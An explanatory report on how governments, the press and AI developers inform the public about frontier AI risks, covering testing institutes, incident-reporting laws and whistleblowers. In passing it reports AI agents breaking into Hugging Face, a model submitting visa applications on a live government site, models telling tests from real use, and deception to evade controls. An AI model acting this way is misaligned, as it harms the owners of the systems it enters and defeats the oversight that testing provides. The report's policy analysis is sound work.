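# How governments and the press inform the public about frontier AI risks

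## Frontier AI risks and the routes by which citizens hear of them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week to write, program, look things up and ask for advice. These systems can also cause serious harm, and the company that built a system usually learns of a danger first. Citizens hear of it later from their government, the press or the company itself. What they hear affects how they protect themselves, how they vote and which laws they will accept.

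### What frontier AI is

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models covered by this definition change as the technology advances, and in 2023 they were the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The paper also describes AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The agents of that year got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks, so anyone whose understanding of agents still dates from 2023 is now mistaken about them.

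Officials also differ on which AI systems to include. The UK paper excludes the image generator DALL·E 3 as too narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the same summit, counts it as general-purpose.

Frontier models gain their abilities through training, not from rules that developers write by hand. Developers run an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each next word, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. They then train the model on smaller, selected data sets to steer it towards the behaviour they want. The method works very well, but as the UK government acknowledges, nobody can reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model will gain, and some are discovered only after release.

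### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is misuse, such as a criminal asking a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code that exploits it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that those models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

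An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as when a chatbot gives confident, bad advice to someone asking about chest pain. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a company that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

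Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In one still hypothetical example, an agent copies itself onto computers its developer does not own and keeps running after the developer shuts down the original. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. They made that judgement before July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

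Bengio and colleagues add another category, systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. Labour statisticians and psychologists can study much of this without a developer's help, so it is easier to get the facts to the public.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows in its comparison of the main risks. The incidents in the public database it uses, which has records up to August 2026, involve harm to people's rights, physical safety and economic assets. Writers can therefore point to a victim and a date when they describe fraud, but to describe loss of control they must mostly explain laboratory studies and theoretical arguments, which is much harder to do in a leaflet or a news story.

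### Why the developer knows first

Facts about frontier AI usually pass from the developer to the government and then to the public, because the developer has the system and knows what data it was trained on, what safety problems arose and how it did on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, which Bengio and colleagues call an information asymmetry. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check, since a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

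Some of the strongest systems are available only inside the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use internally for AI research, generating training data and testing other models. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. Outsiders can examine a model at this stage only if the company lets them.

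Governments have the second-best access to the facts because they have some legal right to them and some private arrangements for getting them. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, requires companies to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model and how they expect to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose or make public. Companies also let government testers try unreleased safeguards.

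Much of the remaining disclosure is up to the company. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's policy "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer decides what that information contains and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

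The developer has the best access to the facts but does not fully understand them. Users often discover abilities that the developer had not foreseen, and the victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release.

### Three routes to the public

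Government-led public education is a state's effort to teach citizens about a risk through reports, campaigns, guidance or schooling. The UK discussion paper is a modest example. It explains a technology and its dangers plainly and is free to read.

Press-led disclosure occurs when news organisations publish facts that a company or government had not made public. An article that only repeats a product announcement informs people, perhaps usefully, but does not count as press-led disclosure.

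In company self-disclosure, a developer publishes facts about its own systems, either by choice or because the law requires it. It usually does this in a system card, which describes a model's test results and safeguards. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A confidential report to a regulator does not count as self-disclosure, since the public may never see it.

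Governments and the press both depend on what developers measure and write down. Bengio and colleagues, for example, base their statement that attackers use AI in real cyber operations partly on security analyses by AI companies. Even when an employee leaks a test result to a reporter, the company chose what to test for. If no developer has looked for a problem, there is no document for a regulator to demand or an insider to leak. Governments and the press depend less on developers for information about released models, which outside researchers can test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addresses this dependence with its principle of "trust but verify", which accepts that developers know their technology best but requires that others can check their claims.

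The routes also depend on each other. Renn's *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication* describes the process as a chain of sources, transmitters and receivers, each of which selects information. Agencies and interest groups pass on what reflects well on their own performance. When journalists receive competing accounts, they tend to focus on the controversy itself.

His best example is radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. In 1981 a Philadelphia physician, Joel Nobel, measured a level in his own home nearly 14 times the usual safety benchmark. Although he had good contacts in the national press, his finding got only passing attention, and no institution took it up. Extensive coverage came after 1985, when a worse case alarmed Pennsylvania state officials and they began a survey.

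### What being informed means

People can have heard of a danger and still be poorly informed about it. The OECD's (2002) guidance on chemical risks, which holds up well for other subjects, sets the more demanding goal that people reach a balanced judgement reflecting the evidence and their own interests and values. It expressly rules out treating risk communication as an attempt to convince people that the communicator has done the right thing. For frontier AI, that goal amounts to four tests, which apply at every step of the work.

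1. What people believe is true.
2. It reaches them in time.
3. Their confidence matches the evidence.
4. They can use it: to protect themselves, to vote or to judge a law.

A message can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an account of an AI accident may be accurate but reach a voter a week after the vote on an accident-reporting law, too late to use in that vote.

The OECD calls prompt communication essential, because attitudes resist change once people have formed them, and describes promptness as "one of the most commonly neglected factors". It advises starting when a credible expert group first draws attention to a possible risk, or when broad public concern first appears. By that rule, communication about frontier AI should have started no later than 2023, when governments held a summit about it.

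*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) states that public bodies must not dismiss a harm because the data are incomplete, or claim a certainty that the data do not support. Presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports is called threat inflation. Playing a danger down is equally a failure to match confidence to the evidence.

Communicators most easily forget to check whether people can use the information they give. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review for people who work on catastrophic risks, gives "inform people about AI risk" as its example of a bad goal because it is too vague to have an audience or lead to any action. Someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice needs to know how often such advice is wrong, while someone judging a bill on incident reporting needs to know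 what companies currently don't disclose. Households can do little about loss of control, so information about that risk is useful almost entirely for civic decisions.

The list excludes trust in the messenger because people can trust a source that is wrong. Surveys of trust help in choosing who should speak, but they do not measure what people have learned.

### Four functions that can conflict

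Building trust is part of risk communication. The *White Paper on Risk Governance*, which Renn wrote for the International Risk Governance Council, lists four functions that most analysts assign to risk communication: helping people understand a risk, helping them change their behaviour and cope with disasters, building confidence in the institutions that manage the risk, and letting people take part in decisions and in settling disputes about them. Renn warns that institutions cannot produce trust and can only accumulate it through their performance.

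Risk communicators learned from failure that success at one function does not carry over to the others. Renn recounts that experts first tried to teach the public to think in probabilities, mainly by comparing one risk with another, but audiences rejected the comparisons. They then turned to persuasion. Many people gave up unhealthy habits, but most remained unconvinced that the authorities were handling technological risks properly. Two-way exchange, in which risk managers are also supposed to learn, came after these failures.

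The four functions can also conflict. If a government institute finds that a popular model's safeguards are weak, a full account improves public understanding but may well damage confidence in the officials who oversee the developer. A short instruction, such as "never give an AI agent your bank password", encourages safer behaviour, but voters learn nothing from it about how uncertain the experts are. Involving citizens in the decision exposes disagreements that an agency worried about its reputation would prefer to keep private. The *Best practices* review accepts that a single message need not serve all four functions. It allows persuasion but considers it unethical to leave out conflicting information in order to persuade. An agency that wants to be believed will be most tempted to do so when the news is bad.

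### The case for each route

The strongest case for government-led education has three premises. First, governments can compel disclosure. SB 53 already does so in part, and the policy proposal *Radical Optionality* would expand this with new information-gathering powers. Second, governments can reach everyone, including people who don't follow the news. The OECD's *Trends in Risk Communication Policies and Practices* treats informing citizens about the risks they face as a key responsibility of the state. Third, governments can keep sensitive information secure. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. If all three premises hold, a government can know more than any newspaper and inform more people, without revealing details that would help an attacker.

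The case for the press rests on three premises: that it is independent of the companies and officials it reports on, that it is quick, and that it publishes what they would rather keep quiet. By comparison, major legislation takes years, and even the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, draws only on evidence published before December 2025. The third premise matters because companies have reasons other than security to keep quiet. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, admitting that models work with little human oversight could bring a company unwelcome scrutiny. If these premises hold, the press will reveal the facts that a company hides and that a government has missed or prefers not to disclose.

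Each later step in informing the public tests at least one of these six premises. The steps range from getting the facts and deciding what to withhold to measuring what people learned.

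## What governments learn from AI developers and what they publish

Governments get facts about frontier AI by testing models, requiring developers to report dangerous events, and using legal powers to demand documents. Whichever method they use, separate rules govern what officials learn from companies and what they tell the public, so a government can learn a lot and still leave its citizens uninformed.

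### Testing models

Before releasing a model, a developer may give government staff access to it. The staff try to make the model do something dangerous, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. Neither British law nor US federal law requires developers to allow this testing. Both countries rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access next time.

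The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, publishes many of its evaluations. In September 2026, for example, it publicly reported how a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated cyberattacks.

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left its work more or less unchanged. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered officials to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

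CAISI used to publish assessments of models' capabilities and how they compared. In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies, so its findings, such as how well a model writes malicious code, could still reach officials but not the public. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House spokeswoman it quotes praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation, but did not address the instruction to stop publishing.

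Publication had not resumed by November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI had no permanent head. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, also told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for that arrangement is thinner than the evidence that publication stopped, since Congress was openly asking about the missing reports in August.

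The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy, and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, but if the centre publishes nothing, extra money would make only officials better informed. OpenAI's wishes, at least, cannot explain the lack of published findings, because the company lobbied to preserve the centre's role and asked for it to have more resources.

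The US government's road safety agency crashes cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies inside and shares the data with the public. The public lacks comparable data about AI, and there is no settled way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through will miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way. Even if a government published all the results of such a test, it would be informing people badly.

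### Requiring incident reports

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to notify an authority of dangerous events, a duty known as incident reporting.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (section 22757.13, reproduced by Counsel Stack). New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also gives developers 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, one of whom sponsored it. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed number of hours for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report "without undue delay",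 according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that overstepped their instructions.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No right to the report. An anonymized yearly summary, first due 1 January 2027 |
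| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | No right to the report. An anonymized yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from learning of one; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; in the 24-hour case, police or a public safety agency | Incident reports probably confidential. Summary and redacted report of a yearly audit, from 2028 |
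| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish; officials must keep the information confidential |

A developer that discovers it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt as a result has 15 days to report the incident to California. The report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. Journalists have no right to see the report, because state law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act.

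The public would first hear of the event from the state nearly a year later, in the yearly report due on 1 January 2028 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information", so a reader could learn that a company lost control of a model, but not which company or whether they use that model. In New York the developer would have to report within days instead of weeks, but the public would wait just as long. New York also keeps the developer's report exempt from its freedom-of-information law after the office forwards it to another agency. The 24-hour rule is more promising because police who hear of a continuing danger can warn people, although neither state's reporting section requires them to.

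Anonymity is also hard to achieve among a handful of companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, recommends broad categories instead of narrative text, with enough reports in each category to protect the people and companies involved. With so few frontier developers, the categories would have to be very broad, and voters might learn almost nothing useful from them.

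The larger gap is in what counts as an incident. SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or loss of control of a model only if death or bodily injury results. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York replaced an earlier definition, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, with this one. The change widened New York's reporting duty, but it still doesn't cover many alarming events because they hurt nobody.

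One part of California's definition covers events before any harm occurs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside the enacted text, though it leaves a full legal judgement to others. If that reading is right, California's first yearly report could list no incidents for 2026. The report would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how often AI agents misbehave.

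The EU's definition also depends on actual harm, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, with deadlines that vary by the kind of incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment sends some of these reports directly to the AI Office instead of to member states. The amendment doesn't change the deadlines. It may help the AI Office track incidents across Europe, but it gives citizens no new access to the reports.

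### Why the laws keep reports secret

The RAISE Act deliberately keeps incident reports within government, while treating some other documents as public. One finding in the New York State Senate bill calls for developers' disclosures to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The next finding, on incident reports, is about informing public authorities.

There is a serious argument for keeping incident reports confidential. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out. Those details help other developers prevent the next accident, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much, so a company that expects publication has a reason to write as little as possible.

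An EU aviation regulation requires airlines and others to report safety occurrences, protects people who report honest mistakes, and removes identifying details from the reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* treats this as proof that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment, and proposes a similar approach for AI. The aviation example supports keeping names out of reports, but it gives much less support to withholding the facts of what went wrong, which citizens need to judge an AI law.

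The same state laws make other documents public. New York requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026) requires the developer to describe and justify each kind of redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

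Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. According to Carahsoft's guide to the law, a summary and a redacted audit report must be published within 30 days, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2028, Illinois residents should therefore be able to read what an outside auditor found at a frontier company. The bill's publication requirements apply to the audit results, while incident reports go to state officials, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

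### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on the department's live website. The Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

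The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. The Force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to a White House account given to Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Force's job as coordinating policy and reporting within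 120 days. By comparison, Europe's data protection law requires companies to report a breach to a named authority within 72 hours or face fines.

A company may still find it unwise to ignore the White House. The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their definition of an incident, as Hoefer describes it, is much broader than California's. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before they restart the system.

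The visa applications look like this kind of incident. No one was hurt, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. The federal practices use the broadest American definition of an incident and would cover the event, but they are voluntary, and reports made under them go to three federal agencies, not to the public.

Federal reporting could also replace some state reporting with few people noticing. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rule if the standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that follows the substitute may not have to report to California at all. New York allows a similar substitution but requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time. If federal rules ever qualify, California's yearly summary could omit incidents that New York's would still include.

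By November the administration was putting more weight on incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of designing the reporting system, described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story. The officials also discussed relief from legal liability, but accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, and the Reuters story likewise mentions critical infrastructure providers. The relief is therefore more likely to be for victims of attacks than for AI developers.

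The public learned of the visa case soon after the government did. Anthropic notified the State Department on a Thursday and published its own report the next day without naming the systems affected. The department told the press which website was affected, how many applications were involved, and that it had processed none of them. No law required the department to disclose these details, which Anthropic had left out.

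### Demanding documents under legal power

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check that it is following the law. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for sending false or misleading answers.

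Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer how often its agents left their test environment during the past year, and the company must answer. The AI Office would then have a figure that the press does not. Article 78 requires officials to protect confidential business information and security interests, and nothing in Article 91 makes the Commission publish the answer, so the figure becomes public only if the Commission releases it or somebody leaks it. A citizen can request the document under the EU's access rules, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or a continuing investigation.

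US federal investigators work under similar limits. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to produce documents, and federal law exempts those documents from freedom-of-information requests. There are good reasons for this, since publishing every document may ruin the case and harm a company that did nothing wrong. But the public may have to wait until the case ends to learn what the investigators know.

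### Expert reports backed by governments

Governments also inform the public by paying experts to explain what is already known, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final content. Governments have more control over the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

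This independence protects the text from ministers who want it softened. But the writers still have no power to demand facts, so their report can explain a danger clearly and still miss an event that would have changed how readers saw it.

Its intended readers are mainly policymakers. Anyone can download it for free, but few people will read a long research synthesis on their own initiative, and most citizens who hear of it probably do so through the news. To use it to inform the public, officials would have to summarize its findings and get the summary to people who weren't looking for it.

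The United States has commissioned a narrower report. At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess AI risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. These advisers answer to the president, so the report will come from inside the administration whose policy it assesses. One of them, the investor David Sacks, has warned, perhaps correctly, that overzealous testing could slow the deployment of models.

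### The power to learn and the will to tell

Governments can compel AI developers to disclose information, but in a narrower sense than the case for government-led education requires. California can compel a developer to report certain harmful events to the state, and the European Commission can compel answers to a much wider range of questions. Neither power obliges the government to pass on what it learns in a form that citizens could use.

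A government's legal power over developers does not determine how much it publishes either. The UK institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model, yet it publishes what it finds. CAISSI's predecessor had similar voluntary access and also published its findings until officials told it to stop. Officials needed no new law to make that decision, and a future administration could reverse it just as easily. People who rely on government for facts about frontier AI therefore depend on current officials' willingness to publish them, and officials may become unwilling when the facts are embarrassing.

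Legislators could reduce this dependence by requiring the government to publish as well as requiring companies to report. New York already has a workable rule under which developers publish their own safety documents, remove what is dangerous or secret, and explain the removals. If the government applied the same rule to incident reports after a fixed delay, readers could see what happened and roughly how much the state had withheld. Some companies would probably report less candidly, so the law would need to penalize hiding an incident and protect those who report one promptly.

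## How reporters, insiders and outside researchers bring facts out

If a company and the government both keep quiet about a danger, the public can still learn of it from an employee who has seen the evidence or an outside researcher who has tested the company's systems. A reporter then has to check the claim and give readers good reason to believe it.

### How a press disclosure is made

A disclosure usually begins with a source who contacts a reporter or has been talking to one for months. Some sources bring documents. An email is better evidence than a recollection because it records what somebody knew and when, but a source can hand over only the emails that support their side.

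The reporter then looks for corroboration from a second person who knows the fact first-hand or from a record that the source did not write. Two employees who heard the same rumour from the same colleague do not corroborate each other. Asking an outside engineer whether the claim is technically plausible also helps, because even an honest source can misread a test result.

Before publishing, reporters put each damaging claim to the company and give it time to answer. The company may correct a mistake or supply a fact that changes the story. It also learns that somebody has talked, so reporters word their questions carefully to avoid exposing the source.

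When editors name a source, readers can judge what the person could have known and what they might gain by speaking. Employees who could lose their jobs often refuse to be named, and a good newspaper then explains why it left out the name and how the person got the information.

Publication often brings out more facts, because other people come forward and other newsrooms start investigating. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters later reported that the agent involved had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

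### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded warnings from two employees. Months before the break-in, the two had written that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

The main evidence was emails the Times had seen. According to the story, executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures. The Times also saw messages in which staff asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. It did not name the two employees, saying they were not authorized to speak publicly.

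OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and recognized "a need to move faster" on security. The story includes no answer from him on whether executives had dismissed the two warnings.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. The Times described the emails without reproducing them, so outsiders could not see how specific the warnings were or which executives received them. It is unclear whether the reporters read the executives' reply or only heard about it. The claim that nothing changed comes only from the people who had complained. Later in the article, "two OpenAI employees" say that workers had raised concerns for months. They may be the same two people, in which case fewer people reported the wider pattern than it seems.

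The implied link between the employees' warning and the break-in is even harder to check. The story opens with employees raising an alarm before OpenAI's AI "went rogue", and says that executives ignored them. Better monitoring might have caught the agents early, but the story gives no evidence that heeding the warning would have prevented the break-in. A careful reader could conclude only that employees warned in writing about weak monitoring and that executives probably put the release schedule first.

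### What outside researchers can find

The Times could name witnesses for its broader claim that OpenAI neglected security. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into its systems. They could have read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's head of information security wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

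In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report was neglected until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company fixed the flaw and mentioned it without details in its release notes, so most users probably learned of it from the press, if at all.

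These researchers looked for the problem without waiting for OpenAI to do so, but they could examine only what they could reach from outside. Neither flaw concerned how an unreleased model behaves in a test. They would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to study that. OpenAI did cooperate with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a detailed report in August.

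### What insiders risk

Employees at AI companies often sign confidentiality agreements, and some hold shares worth far more than their salary. A company that can threaten both the shares and the salary has strong leverage over them. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, says these agreements discourage even people who want to approach the federal government.

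In the best-known case, in 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers they feared involved no lawbreaking.

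California's SB 53 partly addresses that objection. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53. It may therefore have protected the two OpenAI employees when they emailed their executives, but it did not protect them when they talked to the Times.

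The EU's AI Office runs an online channel where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive covers those reports and can also protect people who go public, mainly when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or when the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger. This helps the press more than anything in SB 53 does, but the directive only protects people who report breaches of the law, so it offers little to an engineer whose company is taking a foolish but legal risk.

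The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover current and former employees as well as contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The same summary says the worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. It doesn't list reporters, so the bill would do little for someone who leaks to a newspaper.

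The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried to get it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. Their subpoenas may bring out more facts, whether or not the whistleblower bill becomes law.

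A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. A Journal reporter then identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site that relayed the Journal's story, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

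OpenAI defended the firings in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had admitted in a public letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to working with outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

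The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reports that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

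Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. The three wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Others, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, took the researchers' side. Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers, but he was reacting to a news report and had no evidence beyond it.

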